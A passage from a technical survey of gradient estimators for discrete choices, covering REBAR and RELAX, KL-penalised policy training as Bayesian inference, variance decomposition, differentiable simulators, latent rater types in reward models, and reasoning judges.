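[f(D) − η f(S̃)] × s(D) + η × ∂f(S)/∂ℓ(j) − η × ∂f(S̃)/∂ℓ(j)

Here s(D) is the score, and η scales the correction. At a low temperature S̃ is close to D, so f(S̃) is close to f(D) and the noisy first term almost disappears. The other two terms are pathwise.

The estimate is unbiased because the three terms with η average to zero. Drawing noise directly produces the same distribution of blends as drawing D first and then noise consistent with it, so either method gives the gradient of the average of f(S). The first gives it as the average of ∂f(S)/∂ℓ(j). The second requires the product rule, since both the probability of D and the blend S̃ depend on the logits, and gives the average of f(S̃) s(D) + ∂f(S̃)/∂ℓ(j). These two averages are equal, so the three terms cancel on average.

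This argument holds for any extension of f, including the squares that bias straight-through, so the choice of extension affects only the variance. It also holds for any temperature and any η, so training can adjust both to minimise the variance. In Tucker and colleagues' autoencoder experiments, REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased estimators they compared. On the nonlinear models, it lost some of that advantage late in training when the temperature was fixed at 0.1, but not when the temperature was adjusted during training.

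The method requires two more evaluations of f, both at relaxed inputs and both with gradients. Tucker and colleagues estimate that each step takes twice the computation of a one-sample estimator. In a model with several layers of discrete variables, the basic method needs a separate pass for each layer.

REBAR also requires an f that is known, differentiable and meaningful on blends. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction with RELAX, which replaces η f in the control variate with a learned function c. Because c can be any differentiable function of the noisy logits, it can be a neural network, and f needs to be evaluated only once, at the real option. The estimate remains unbiased even if c approximates f poorly. Training adjusts c to minimise the variance of the gradient estimate. The average of the estimate does not depend on c,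 so this only requires differentiating the squared estimate.

If f does accept blends, c can include f. Grathwohl and colleagues used f(S) plus a small network as c for their autoencoders, which again takes three evaluations of f. REBAR is the special case without the network. On the problem above with 0.499 in place of 0.45, where the two options differ in loss by only 0.002, RELAX outperformed REBAR because a free-form c, unlike the quadratic f, can slope in the right direction everywhere.

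RELAX did best in the 2021 comparison of coupled estimators. Liu and colleagues later compared it with ReinMax on an autoencoder with 200 yes-or-no variables, using three evaluations of f for each. ReinMax scored higher, with −97.8 against −102.0 for RELAX on handwritten digits and −107.5 against −115.7 on handwritten characters from many alphabets. The RELAX figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues found that the unbiased estimators did better on simpler problems, with fewer variables or larger batches.

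## What must hold for an estimator to carry over from an autoencoder to a policy?

Researchers developed most of these estimators on small autoencoders. A policy trained on reward has the same kind of objective, but f is different, and some of the randomness may come from outside the model.

### The penalised reward as an ELBO

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the reward minus its KL penalty is an evidence lower bound. Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable O, which says whether a response is good, and sets

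p(O = 1 | x, y) = exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is a valid probability if the reward is never positive, which we can ensure by subtracting a constant. Now treat the reference model ρ as the prior over responses and O = 1 as the observed data. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the log, so

log p(O = 1 | x) = log of the sum over y of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)
≥ average over y drawn from π of log[ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/π(y|x)]
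= (1/β) × [average of r(x, y) − β KL(π(y|x) ‖ ρ(y|x))]

The last line is the policy objective divided by β. The policy corresponds to the encoder, ρ to the prior over codes, and exp(r/β) to the decoder's likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible policy:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives

objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(y|x) ‖ π*(y|x))

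This is the identity log p(x) = ELBO + KL in another notation, with β log Z(x) as the ceiling.

Suppose a reference model gives three responses probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), their rewards are (1, 2, 4), and β is the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference. With β = 1, the best policy is (0.22, 0.17, 0.62), which raises the objective from 1.5 at the reference to its maximum of 2.18. With β = 10, the best policy is (0.66, 0.21, 0.13), close to the reference. With β = 0.25, it gives the third response 99.9% of the probability. As β falls to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty gives the policy a distribution to match instead of a single response to find.

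### Zero variance at the optimum

The outcome that the score-function estimator multiplies by the score is

f(y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

At π = π*, the log-ratio term cancels the differences in reward between responses, so f(y) equals β log Z(x) for every response. In the example, f is 2.18 for all three options. With β log Z(x) as the baseline, every gradient estimate is zero, which is the exact gradient. Without a baseline, the estimate for the third logit still has a variance of 1.12 at π*.

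Nobody knows β log Z(x) for a language model, but the leave-one-out baseline doesn't require it, because equal outcomes cancel whatever their value. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) derived the leave-one-out estimator by differentiating half the variance of the log-ratio between the approximation and the posterior, with the samples held fixed. When the approximation equals the posterior, the log-ratio is constant, so the loss and its gradient are zero for any set of samples. This is the score-function counterpart of "sticking the landing", which Roeder and colleagues obtained for pathwise gradients. *VarGrad* also proves that, under some conditions, the leave-one-out baseline is close to the best one when the KL divergence is very large or near zero.

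VarGrad has carried over to language models almost unchanged. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, use it to train on responses from slightly outdated copies of the policy. This works because the squared-error form of the loss is smallest at π* whichever distribution the responses come from, as long as that distribution gives every response a nonzero probability. Some machines can then generate responses continuously while another trains the policy, which made training at least four times faster. According to Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with a version that replaces the estimate of log Z with the mean reward. This replacement is exact only if the current policy generated the responses.

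The guarantee is limited because a policy network may be unable to represent π*, and most training takes place before the optimum. At the start, when π = ρ, the log-ratio is zero, so the noise is the same as with the raw reward alone.

### How far the inference reading holds

The likeness depends on how the training code handles the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two unbiased estimates of the KL divergence, the plain log-ratio and a version with a correction that lowers its variance, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and training was stable. In the loss, the plain log-ratio has an average gradient of zero, like the weight gradient of a naively sampled mixture, and training was unstable at several penalty strengths. The corrected version made training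 collapse when it was in the reward. When it was in the loss, where the widely used GRPO algorithm puts it, training was stable but the gradient was biased. Working through the paper's formula shows that, at each token, this biased gradient reduces KL(ρ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ ρ), the same reversal as in reweighted wake-sleep.

An explicit KL penalty may also matter less than the theory implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a later discussion of the result, reports that such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a set distance. They yield more learned reward at the same KL distance, but no more true reward. Korbak and colleagues also note that the Bayesian view does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

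Taking the reading literally can even do harm when the reward model's scores are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that Bayes' rule would then use a reward of β times the log of the average of exp(r/β). For a normally distributed score with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m + s²/(2β). With m = 2, s = 1 and β = 0.5, the effective reward is 3. The responses with the most uncertain scores get the largest bonus, which is the opposite of what is needed to guard against errors in the reward model.

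*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for whole trajectories, the full record of an agent's actions and the environment's responses. But Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that the equivalence with exact inference requires an environment that responds deterministically. Suppose a tool call succeeds half the time by chance, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 1, Bayes' rule gives successful trajectories a probability of 0.73, but no policy can make the tool succeed more than half the time. The outcome varies between 0 and 1 even under the best policy, so the noise never disappears.

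### Six conditions

The table lists the conditions that the estimators rely on and whether each setting meets them.

| Condition | Estimators that rely on it | Autoencoder | Policy scored by a reward model | Policy acting in an environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f is differentiable in the sampled option | Gumbel-softmax, straight-through, ReinMax, REBAR | Yes | Yes for a neural reward model, no for a verifier | Rarely, outside some simulators |
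| f means something at relaxed inputs | Gumbel-softmax, REBAR | Usually | Doubtful | No |
| f can be evaluated several times per example | Leave-one-out, coupled and stratified estimators | Yes, one decoder pass each | Yes, one new response each | Only if the environment can restart |
| There are few enough options to sum over | Exact sum, stratified estimators | For a single small code | No | Few tools, but each needs its own rollout |
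| There is one choice, not a long chain | All, if they are to have low noise | Often a few choices | No | No |
| Nothing reacts with a jump | All pathwise estimators | Yes | Yes for a neural reward model, no for a verifier | Often not |

A decoder and a neural reward model match in the first row but differ in the second. Gumbel-softmax training gives the decoder blends of codes, so it learns to handle them. A frozen reward model was trained only on real text, which doesn't determine its values between tokens, so its slopes there can mislead, as in the squared extension of the three-option example. An environment usually has no values between commands, because an agent cannot send 60% of one command and 40% of another. Plain score-function estimators need neither condition, and RELAX needs neither if its control variate is a separate network.

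Repeated evaluation works in all three settings when an example can be run again from the start, but it takes up budget. Let W be the variance of the gradient estimate among rollouts for the same prompt, and B the variance of the exact gradient from one prompt to another. If N rollouts are spread over N/m prompts, with m rollouts each, then

variance of the batch gradient = (W + m × B)/N

With W held fixed, more rollouts per prompt can only increase the variance. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one and eight rollouts per prompt at the same total number of rollouts and found higher variance with eight, especially when the prompts came from several domains. Both versions used baselines of equal quality, computed from eight extra rollouts that a real run with m = 1 would not have. The leave-one-out baseline therefore reduces the computation needed to predict the outcome,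 but it also reduces prompt diversity. The same trade-off exists in an autoencoder between codes per image and the number of images, but an extra code requires only a decoder pass, while an extra response requires generating every token again.

Having few choices does not make summing over them practical. An agent with 20 tools can compute the probability of choosing each one, but it has to finish the task 20 times, once for each tool, to learn their outcomes.

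### A long chain that shares one reward

Consider a model that makes T independent yes-or-no choices, each with its own logit and probability ½. The reward is the number of choices that come out as 1, which the model receives only as a total. With the average T/2 as baseline, the estimate for choice t is

(z(t) − ½)² + (z(t) − ½) × [sum over the other choices of (z(i) − ½)]

The first term is always 0.25, the exact gradient. The second is noise from the other choices, with a variance of (T − 1)/16, so its standard deviation is √(T − 1) times the gradient. This noise is zero when there is only one choice, but with 101 choices its standard deviation is ten times the gradient. With 1,001 choices, it takes 1,000 rollouts to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. If each choice received its own reward, the second term would be zero for any T.

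Summed over all T logits, the variance in this example grows with T², because the total reward varies more as T grows. If the reward depends on only one of the choices, the logits of the other T − 1 still receive random gradients of ±0.25, and the total variance is (T − 1)/16. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes this linear growth as a random walk in which each token adds another random step to the sum of scores. It links the resulting spikes in the gradient to training runs that collapse. It also criticizes the usual baseline, the mean reward of a group of responses, for weighting every response equally. The baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance gives more weight to responses with large scores, as the optimal baseline b* does in the three-option case.

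A language model shares its parameters among all the tokens, so the tokens' contributions to the gradient can be correlated. According to *COPC* (2026), the variance of a response's gradient is exactly the sum of the variances of these contributions plus twice the sum of their covariances. If all T choices in the example share one logit, the variance is T(T − 1)/8, twice as much as when they have separate logits. But the gradient also grows, to T/4, so the noise levels off at about 1.4 times the signal. Length is therefore most harmful for behaviour that only a few tokens determine, because the other tokens add noise without adding to the signal.

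*Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) shows that when a policy makes several choices that are independent given the current state, such as the settings of many joints, the baseline for one choice can use the values of all the others without adding bias. An encoder that picks several codes in parallel meets this condition, but a language model does not, because each token affects the ones after it. A token's baseline may therefore use only the prompt and the tokens before it, as *ResT* (2025) explains in its analysis of tool-using models.

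### The part of the variance that a better estimator removes

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018) splits the variance of a policy-gradient estimate into three parts. A state is the situation in which the policy acts, such as a prompt plus everything generated so far.

total variance = state part + action part + trajectory part

- The state part arises because the batch contains only some of the possible states.
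- The action part arises because the policy samples only one action in each state.
- The trajectory part arises because only one continuation follows that action.

The baseline appears only in the action part. Even a perfect baseline that depends on both state and action, with a correction term to keep the estimator unbiased, can at most reduce that part to zero. The same limit applies to summing over all the actions, or to any other improvement in how the estimator treats the choice.

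In an autoencoder with a single code, the code and the image fully determine f, so the variance has no trajectory part. That is why better estimators could reduce the variance so much in those experiments. Suppose instead that an agent picks one of two tools with probability ½ each, and the tools succeed 60% and 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the exact gradient for the first tool's logit is 0.05. With the average reward as baseline, the estimate from one rollout has a variance of 0.06, all of it in the trajectory part. Trying each tool once and summing exactly over the choice gives a variance of 0.03. Averaging two ordinary rollouts with the same baseline also gives 0.03, so removing the randomness of the choice does not reduce the variance here. It does improve on the two-sample leave-one-out estimator, which has a variance of 0.0625 because it must also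 estimate the average reward.

For text, the split depends on what counts as an action. If the action is the whole response, a deterministic reward model leaves no trajectory part, but there are far too many possible responses to sum over. If the action is a single token, the rest of the response is the trajectory. In the example with T separate logits, a perfect baseline conditioned on all the earlier choices lowers the variance for choice t from (T − 1)/16 to (T − t)/16. This halves the total variance over the sequence, and what remains comes from choices the model has not yet made.

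Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues measured these parts of the variance on continuous control tasks. For a point mass moving in a plane, a baseline that depends only on the state removed most of the action part, and what remained was much smaller than the trajectory part. On a simulated humanoid, the trajectory part also dominated when the estimate used the full return. When they replaced much of the return with a learned prediction, which adds bias, the trajectory part shrank and an ideal action-dependent baseline would have helped. However, learned baselines that depended on the action gave about the same variance as those that did not, and both were far above the ideal.

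Earlier papers had nevertheless reported large improvements from action-dependent baselines. One of the methods was LAX, the continuous-action counterpart of RELAX, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues read the published code for three of the methods and found that it departed from the unbiased estimators in the papers. The code for the method of Wu and colleagues was not yet available. The departures in the other three reduced variance but introduced bias, and the gains depended on them. A value function that takes the remaining time into account improved performance more than the action-dependent baselines did.

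*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) finds a related problem in language agents. The average outcome for a prompt is a reasonable baseline when the model answers once, but it becomes inaccurate after many tool calls, when the agent may be close to success or have little chance of it. The paper also warns that rare actions can produce unboundedly large gradients. For a softmax, the norm of the score with respect to the logits is at most √2, so any growth beyond that must come from the network that computes the logits.

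### When the environment jumps

Some environments are differentiable simulators, which are physics programs that automatic differentiation can run through. A robot's policy can then use pathwise gradients with respect to its continuous actions. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, examined when this is an advantage.

Their simplest counterexample is a step function, the kind of jump that also makes pathwise gradients fail for mixture weights. The policy outputs θ + w, where w is standard normal noise, and the reward is 1 if θ + w ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 the true gradient of the average reward is 0.399, the standard normal density at 0, but every pathwise estimate is zero, so the measured variance is also zero.

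Simulators often replace such steps with steep ramps, as in their models of friction. The pathwise estimate is then unbiased in theory. But if the ramp has width 0.01, only about 0.4% of the samples land on it, each with a slope of 100. A batch of 100 samples misses the ramp entirely two times out of three. The estimated gradient and its measured variance are then both zero, although the true variance is about 40. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. Stiff contacts make the slopes large, and chaotic motion multiplies them over time. Both effects raise the measured variance as well as the true variance. For a double pendulum, the pathwise estimate became noisier than the score-function estimate as the horizon grew. Their bound on the variance of the score-function estimate does not depend on the simulator's slopes and, for a given limit on the total cost, grows in proportion to the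 horizon.

They propose a mixture of the two estimates:

combined estimate = α × pathwise + (1 − α) × score function

The variance of the combined estimate is lowest when the weight on the pathwise estimate is α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁), where v₀ is the variance of the score-function estimate and v₁ that of the pathwise estimate. On the step, v₁ is zero, so this rule would put all the weight on the pathwise estimate, which is wrong there. The method, AoBG, therefore also limits α using the distance D between the two estimates. If ε is the margin of error of the score-function estimate and γ is the error the user will accept, α may not exceed (γ − ε)/D, and it is zero if ε is larger than γ. With D = 0.4, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.15, the pathwise estimate gets at most a quarter of the weight.

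In their experiments, discontinuities affected both the speed of training and the solution it reached. In one task, a ball had to transfer as much momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. The pathwise gradient pushed the aim past the point where the ball missed the bar, and training never recovered. Training with the score function or the mixture settled on an aim a safe distance from that point. In a tennis-like game, the policy trained with the pathwise gradient kept missing balls, while the other two learned to return them, slightly faster with the mixture. With soft springs and no jumps, the pathwise estimator performed best.

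### Bias or variance: the 2026 re-examination

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias leads to poor weights in a mixture based on variance alone. But AoBG worked only when γ was set separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the margin of error was so wide that AoBG often set α to zero and discarded useful slopes.

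Their replacement, DDCG, asks whether the slopes vary enough to explain how much f varies. It uses the variance-based weight only if

variance of the slopes + margin ≥ 2(1 − c) × (variance of f)/σ² − 2 × (average slope)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c sets how far f may depart from a quadratic. The formula comes from the quadratic case. If f(w) = gw + ½Lw², the variance of f is g²σ² + ½L²σ⁴, the average slope is g and the variance of the slopes is L²σ². With c = 0 and no margin, the two sides are equal. On the step at θ = 0, f has a variance of 0.25 and every slope is zero. With c = 0.3 the right side is 0.35 and the left side is only the margin. If the margin is smaller than 0.35, the test fails and DDCG falls back on the score function. A single setting, c = 0.3, matched or beat AoBG on all the original tasks, including with small batches, and any c between 0.1 and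 0.9 worked about equally well. On the pushing task with stiff springs, the test kept the variance-based weight, which suggests that the difficulty there was variance and not bias.

Onoda and colleagues then asked whether bias matters in ordinary robot control. Their second method, IVW-H, does not test for jumps. It computes the variance-based weight separately for each time step and action dimension, using the spread across parallel rollouts, and mixes the gradients with respect to the actions before backpropagating through the policy network. They tried it on three standard tasks. Two had stiffer contacts than usual, 10 times stiffer for a four-legged robot (Ant) and 50 times for a one-legged one (Hopper). IVW-H had the best results on both, and AoBG did no better than the simple variance-based mixture, even after tuning. On the third task, balancing a pole, every method except the pure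 score function did about equally well. They conclude that variance is the main obstacle on these benchmarks. Three tasks are too few to establish this for robotics in general, and they did not test DDCG on them.

Mixing by variance is riskier for discrete choices, where the low-variance estimate is usually the biased one. In the three-option example with squared extensions, the straight-through estimate for the third logit has a variance of 0.065, and the score-function estimate with the average baseline has a variance of 0.446. The variance rule therefore gives straight-through 87% of the weight, and the mixture averages −0.005 when the true gradient is 0.25. Larger batches do not help, because both variances shrink by the same factor and the weight stays the same. AoBG's distance check would detect the error, since the two estimates differ by 0.29 on average, but only with enough samples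 to make the score-function estimate precise.

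## How are gradients taken through choices inside a reward model?

An ordinary reward model contains no discrete choices, so backpropagation alone can train it on raters' comparisons of responses. Discrete choices arise when the model includes a hidden variable, such as the type of rater who made a comparison, or when the reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Rater types and verdicts have few possible values, and each takes little compute to evaluate, so training can sum over them exactly. Written reasoning has far too many possible versions to sum over, so training has to sample it.

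### A hidden type of rater

Suppose there are K types of rater, and type u scores responses with its own reward function r_u. The weight w(u) is the share of raters who belong to type u, given by a softmax over K logits. If a rater prefers response A to response B, the probability of that choice is

P = w(1) L(1) + … + w(K) L(K), where L(u) = sigmoid(r_u(A) − r_u(B))

Training maximises log P. The derivative of P with respect to a logit is the familiar probability times (outcome minus average), with L as the outcome. The logarithm divides this by P:

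∂log P/∂ℓ(j) = w(j) × (L(j) − P)/P = w(j) L(j)/P − w(j)

By Bayes' rule, w(j) L(j)/P is the posterior probability that the rater belongs to type j, given the choice. The gradient is therefore the posterior minus the weight. With weights (0.6, 0.4) and likelihoods (0.9, 0.3), P is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, the posteriors are (0.818, 0.182), and the gradient is (0.218, −0.218).

This calculation requires no sampling. It needs K scores for each response, one per type, which takes little extra computation if the types share a network and differ only in the last layer. Each type's reward parameters receive the gradient they would get if that type were the only one, multiplied by that type's posterior probability.

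Sampling a type and using log L as its outcome would add noise and change the objective from log P to the average of log L, which is lower. The gradient for the first logit would be 0.264 instead of 0.218. Over a whole dataset, the average of log L is linear in the weights, so for fixed types it is largest when one type has all the weight.

The exact gradient is zero when each type's weight equals its mean posterior over all raters. Expectation–maximisation (EM) uses this condition to set the weights. It computes the posteriors, sets each weight to the mean posterior of its type, updates each type on the data weighted by that type's posterior, and repeats. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) applies a variational version of EM to DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and proves that the updates converge to a stationary point of the ELBO.

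An exact gradient can still lead to the wrong weights. Suppose 66% of anonymous raters choose A. The data fit two rater types with weights 0.6 and 0.4 that choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, but they fit equally well with equal weights and probabilities 0.9 and 0.42, or with a single type that chooses A with probability 0.66. Comparisons among more responses narrow the possibilities, but *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes an explicit construction proving that different mixtures of this kind can still produce identical data. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies a weaker requirement for two rater types, that such failures occur only for a negligible set of parameter values.

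Several labels from the same person help much more. In the example, a rater who faces two comparisons like this one picks the A-like response both times with probability 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.3² ≈ 0.52 if there are two types, but only 0.66² ≈ 0.44 if there is one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with anonymous labels, no method in a class that covers most practical learning algorithms can consistently estimate how much preferences vary between raters. Pairs of labels from the same person make consistent estimation possible. Additional labels from the same person also sharpen the posterior, because the likelihoods multiply. After three choices, each with likelihoods (0.9, 0.3), the posterior is (0.976, 0.024).

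If two types begin with identical rewards, each type's posterior probability equals its weight, the weight gradient is zero, and the types never separate. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) avoids this by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to two copies of a model. In a toy problem with two annotators, this recovered both sets of preferences without annotator labels.

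### Inferring the type from past choices

To serve an individual, the reward model must estimate that person's type. An encoder can read the rater's past choices and output a probability q(u) for each type. Training then maximises

ELBO = average under q of log L(u) − KL(q ‖ w)

This is a small variational autoencoder in which the type is the code and the rater's next choice is the data point. The exact encoder gradient is again q(j) times (outcome minus average), where the outcome is log L(u) − log[q(u)/w(u)]. With only a few types, even the encoder is unnecessary, because Bayes' rule can be applied directly. For four types and eight past comparisons, applying it takes only 64 response scores.

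The best-known variational method uses a continuous variable instead of a discrete one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each rater by a vector z. An encoder maps a few of the rater's past comparisons to a normal distribution, and the reward model receives a sample of z alongside the prompt and response. The sample has the form μ + σε and the reward is differentiable in z, so the pathwise estimator applies. Because training covers a continuous range of z, the reward's gradients with respect to z are meaningful, which avoids the bias that comes from blending discrete options.

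Poddar and colleagues simulated raters with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each rater judged responses by one quality, and the test focused on pairs of responses that the raters disagreed about. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the comparison with larger language models. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

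| Reward model | Two types, GPT-2 (2024) | Four types, GPT-2 (2024) | Two types, Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | Four types, Llama 3.1 8B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 49.8 | 53.5 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Variational preference learning | 74.8 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Swap-guided version | – | – | 63.7 | 62.2 |

In the 2026 runs, the variational method did no better than a single reward model. With four types, the encoder output the same distribution for every rater at every KL penalty tested, and the reward model ignored z. This posterior collapse is common in autoencoders with strong decoders. The reward model can get most of the information it needs from the prompt and response, so ignoring z and reducing the KL penalty to zero is an easy solution. With two types, 91% of the dimensions of z varied between raters, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The single reward model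 also scored much higher on two types in 2026 than in 2024, so the test pairs were probably less divisive.

The problem was in the objective, since the pathwise estimator already gave low-variance gradients. Kim and Kim keep that estimator. They create an artificial opposite for each rater by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, and train the encoder to give the two raters means of opposite sign. They also make the distribution of z more flexible and change how the reward model uses it. With four types, these changes raised accuracy by about five points.

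*Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete variable that selects one of K codes, each representing a factor behind people's preferences. A posterior network takes the comparison as input, and a prior network takes only the prompt. During training, the language model receives Gumbel-softmax blends of the codes, which shift gradually from the posterior's blends to the prior's. The model learns to handle these blends, as an autoencoder's decoder does. An exact sum over the codes was also feasible, because the code enters just before the output layer. Evaluating 32 codes would repeat that layer 32 times but run the rest of the network only once.

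The method raised preference accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points in seven of nine combinations of language model and training algorithm, and lowered it in the other two. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 test pairs, so its standard error is about 1.4 points. Accuracy peaked at 32 to 64 codes. The prior network takes only the prompt as input, so two people who disagree about the same prompt get the same distribution over codes.

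### What wrong weights do to a minority

A single reward model is equivalent to a mixture with all its weight on one type. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on choices from two groups of raters, simulated with GPT-4. It predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and 42.0%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. Accuracy on the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

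Errors in learned weights can have a similar effect. Suppose response A is worth 1 point more than B to the majority and 2 points less to the minority. With the true weights of 0.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, the average difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and a policy trained on the average reward learns to prefer B. If the learned weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and the policy learns to prefer A.

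A weight that is too small also slows the minority type's learning. Suppose the minority type gives a choice probability 0.9 and the majority type gives it 0.3. The minority type gets 67% of the credit for that choice if its weight is 0.4, but only 14% if its weight is 0.05. The majority type gets the rest and wrongly drifts towards minority preferences. If the types are correct, the exact gradient pushes the weight back up, but that gradient is w(j) × (L(j)/P − 1), so it is tiny when the weight is tiny.

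Chakraborty and colleagues treat each rater's group as the hidden variable. Their EM procedure assigns each rater entirely to the group whose reward model best explains that rater's choices, so it learns no weights and no gradient passes through the assignment. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In the experiment, the procedure sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds. On one pair of groups, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 60.0% of comparisons by the minority's criteria, against 45.1% for a policy trained with a single reward model fitted to a ten-to-one mix of the groups.

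Hard assignment is also biased when raters provide few labels. In the two-type example, if each rater makes one choice, everyone who picks A is assigned to type 1 and everyone else to type 2. This gives shares of (0.66, 0.34) instead of the true (0.6, 0.4), which the mean posterior would recover. More labels per rater reduce the error from hard assignment.

Maximising the worst-off group's reward also requires comparing rewards between groups, but pairwise choices do not make those rewards comparable. Poddar and colleagues point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can therefore change which group looks worst off without changing any predicted choice. They solve a related problem in their own method by replacing the raw reward with the probability that a response beats other responses, which always lies between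 0 and 1.

If the data include group labels, there is no hidden choice to differentiate through. *PAFO* (2026) uses such labels to fine-tune a majority-dominated reward model separately on each minority's data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises the maximin method for treating groups as if they had nothing in common, and gives the groups' reward models a shared feature extractor.

### Judges that write before they decide

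A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes its reasoning c, and then names the better response. *S2J* (2025) states the usual training setup, in which the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Let h(c) be the probability of the correct verdict after reasoning c. The objective is the average of h(c), and its gradient has two parts:

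gradient = average over c of [h(c) × score of c + gradient of h(c)]

The first part is a score-function estimate for the reasoning, with h(c) as the outcome, and the second is ordinary backpropagation through the verdict's probability. Standard training also samples the verdict and uses the resulting 0 or 1 instead of h(c).

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived this estimator for question answering, with the reference answer in place of the correct verdict. They used Rao-Blackwellization to prove that its variance is never higher than that of the estimator that samples an answer, and added a leave-one-out baseline to the reasoning part.

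How much noise this removes depends on how far the judge's reasoning has already determined the verdict. If every piece of reasoning leaves h at 0.7, the 0/1 reward has a variance of 0.21, all of it from sampling the verdict. If 70% of the reasoning leaves h at 0.99 and the rest at 0.01, sampling the verdict accounts for only about 5% of the variance. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests that the second case is typical, concluding that when a judge reasons in text first, the verdict token only records a commitment already made in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with a small gain from using exact probabilities. Starting from 33.3% on a broad knowledge test, their 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 46.9% with exact probabilities and 47.0% with sampled answers checked by another model.

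The exact sum has another advantage when samples agree. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each input and subtracts the group's mean reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that for a two-way verdict the average update from a group of n is proportional to

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (difference in expected reward between the verdicts)

If a judge picks the same side 95% of the time, all eight samples in a group agree 66% of the time. Their 0/1 rewards are then equal, so the group contributes no gradient. Using h(c) as the reward would still separate reasoning that leads to a confident correct verdict from reasoning that only narrowly favors the correct one.

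*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge of this kind, which writes a verdict instead of outputting a number. It scored 90.8 on the reward-model benchmark RM-Bench, against 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. However, a model generated the labels for this comparison, and the developers have not validated the judge against the preferences of people who use Indian languages. On JudgeBench, its score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. A developer could recover some of these cases by appending the verdict tag at the limit and reading the probabilities there.

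Reward models that learn to reason do not always outperform those that output only a number. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports a RewardBench score of 91.4 for RM-R1, an early 32-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning, while a 27-billion-parameter model that outputs only a number scored 93.8.

The reasoning a judge model writes before its verdict changes the probability of a correct verdict, so the reasoning's part of the gradient is generally not zero. Some training recipes drop that part. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward depends only on the verdict token, so the gradient reduces to the gradient of that token's log-probability. They partly compensate by also training on reasoning, written by a larger model, that led to correct verdicts. Their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1 on four benchmarks, up from 57.3 for its base model,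 but new training data also contributed to the gain.

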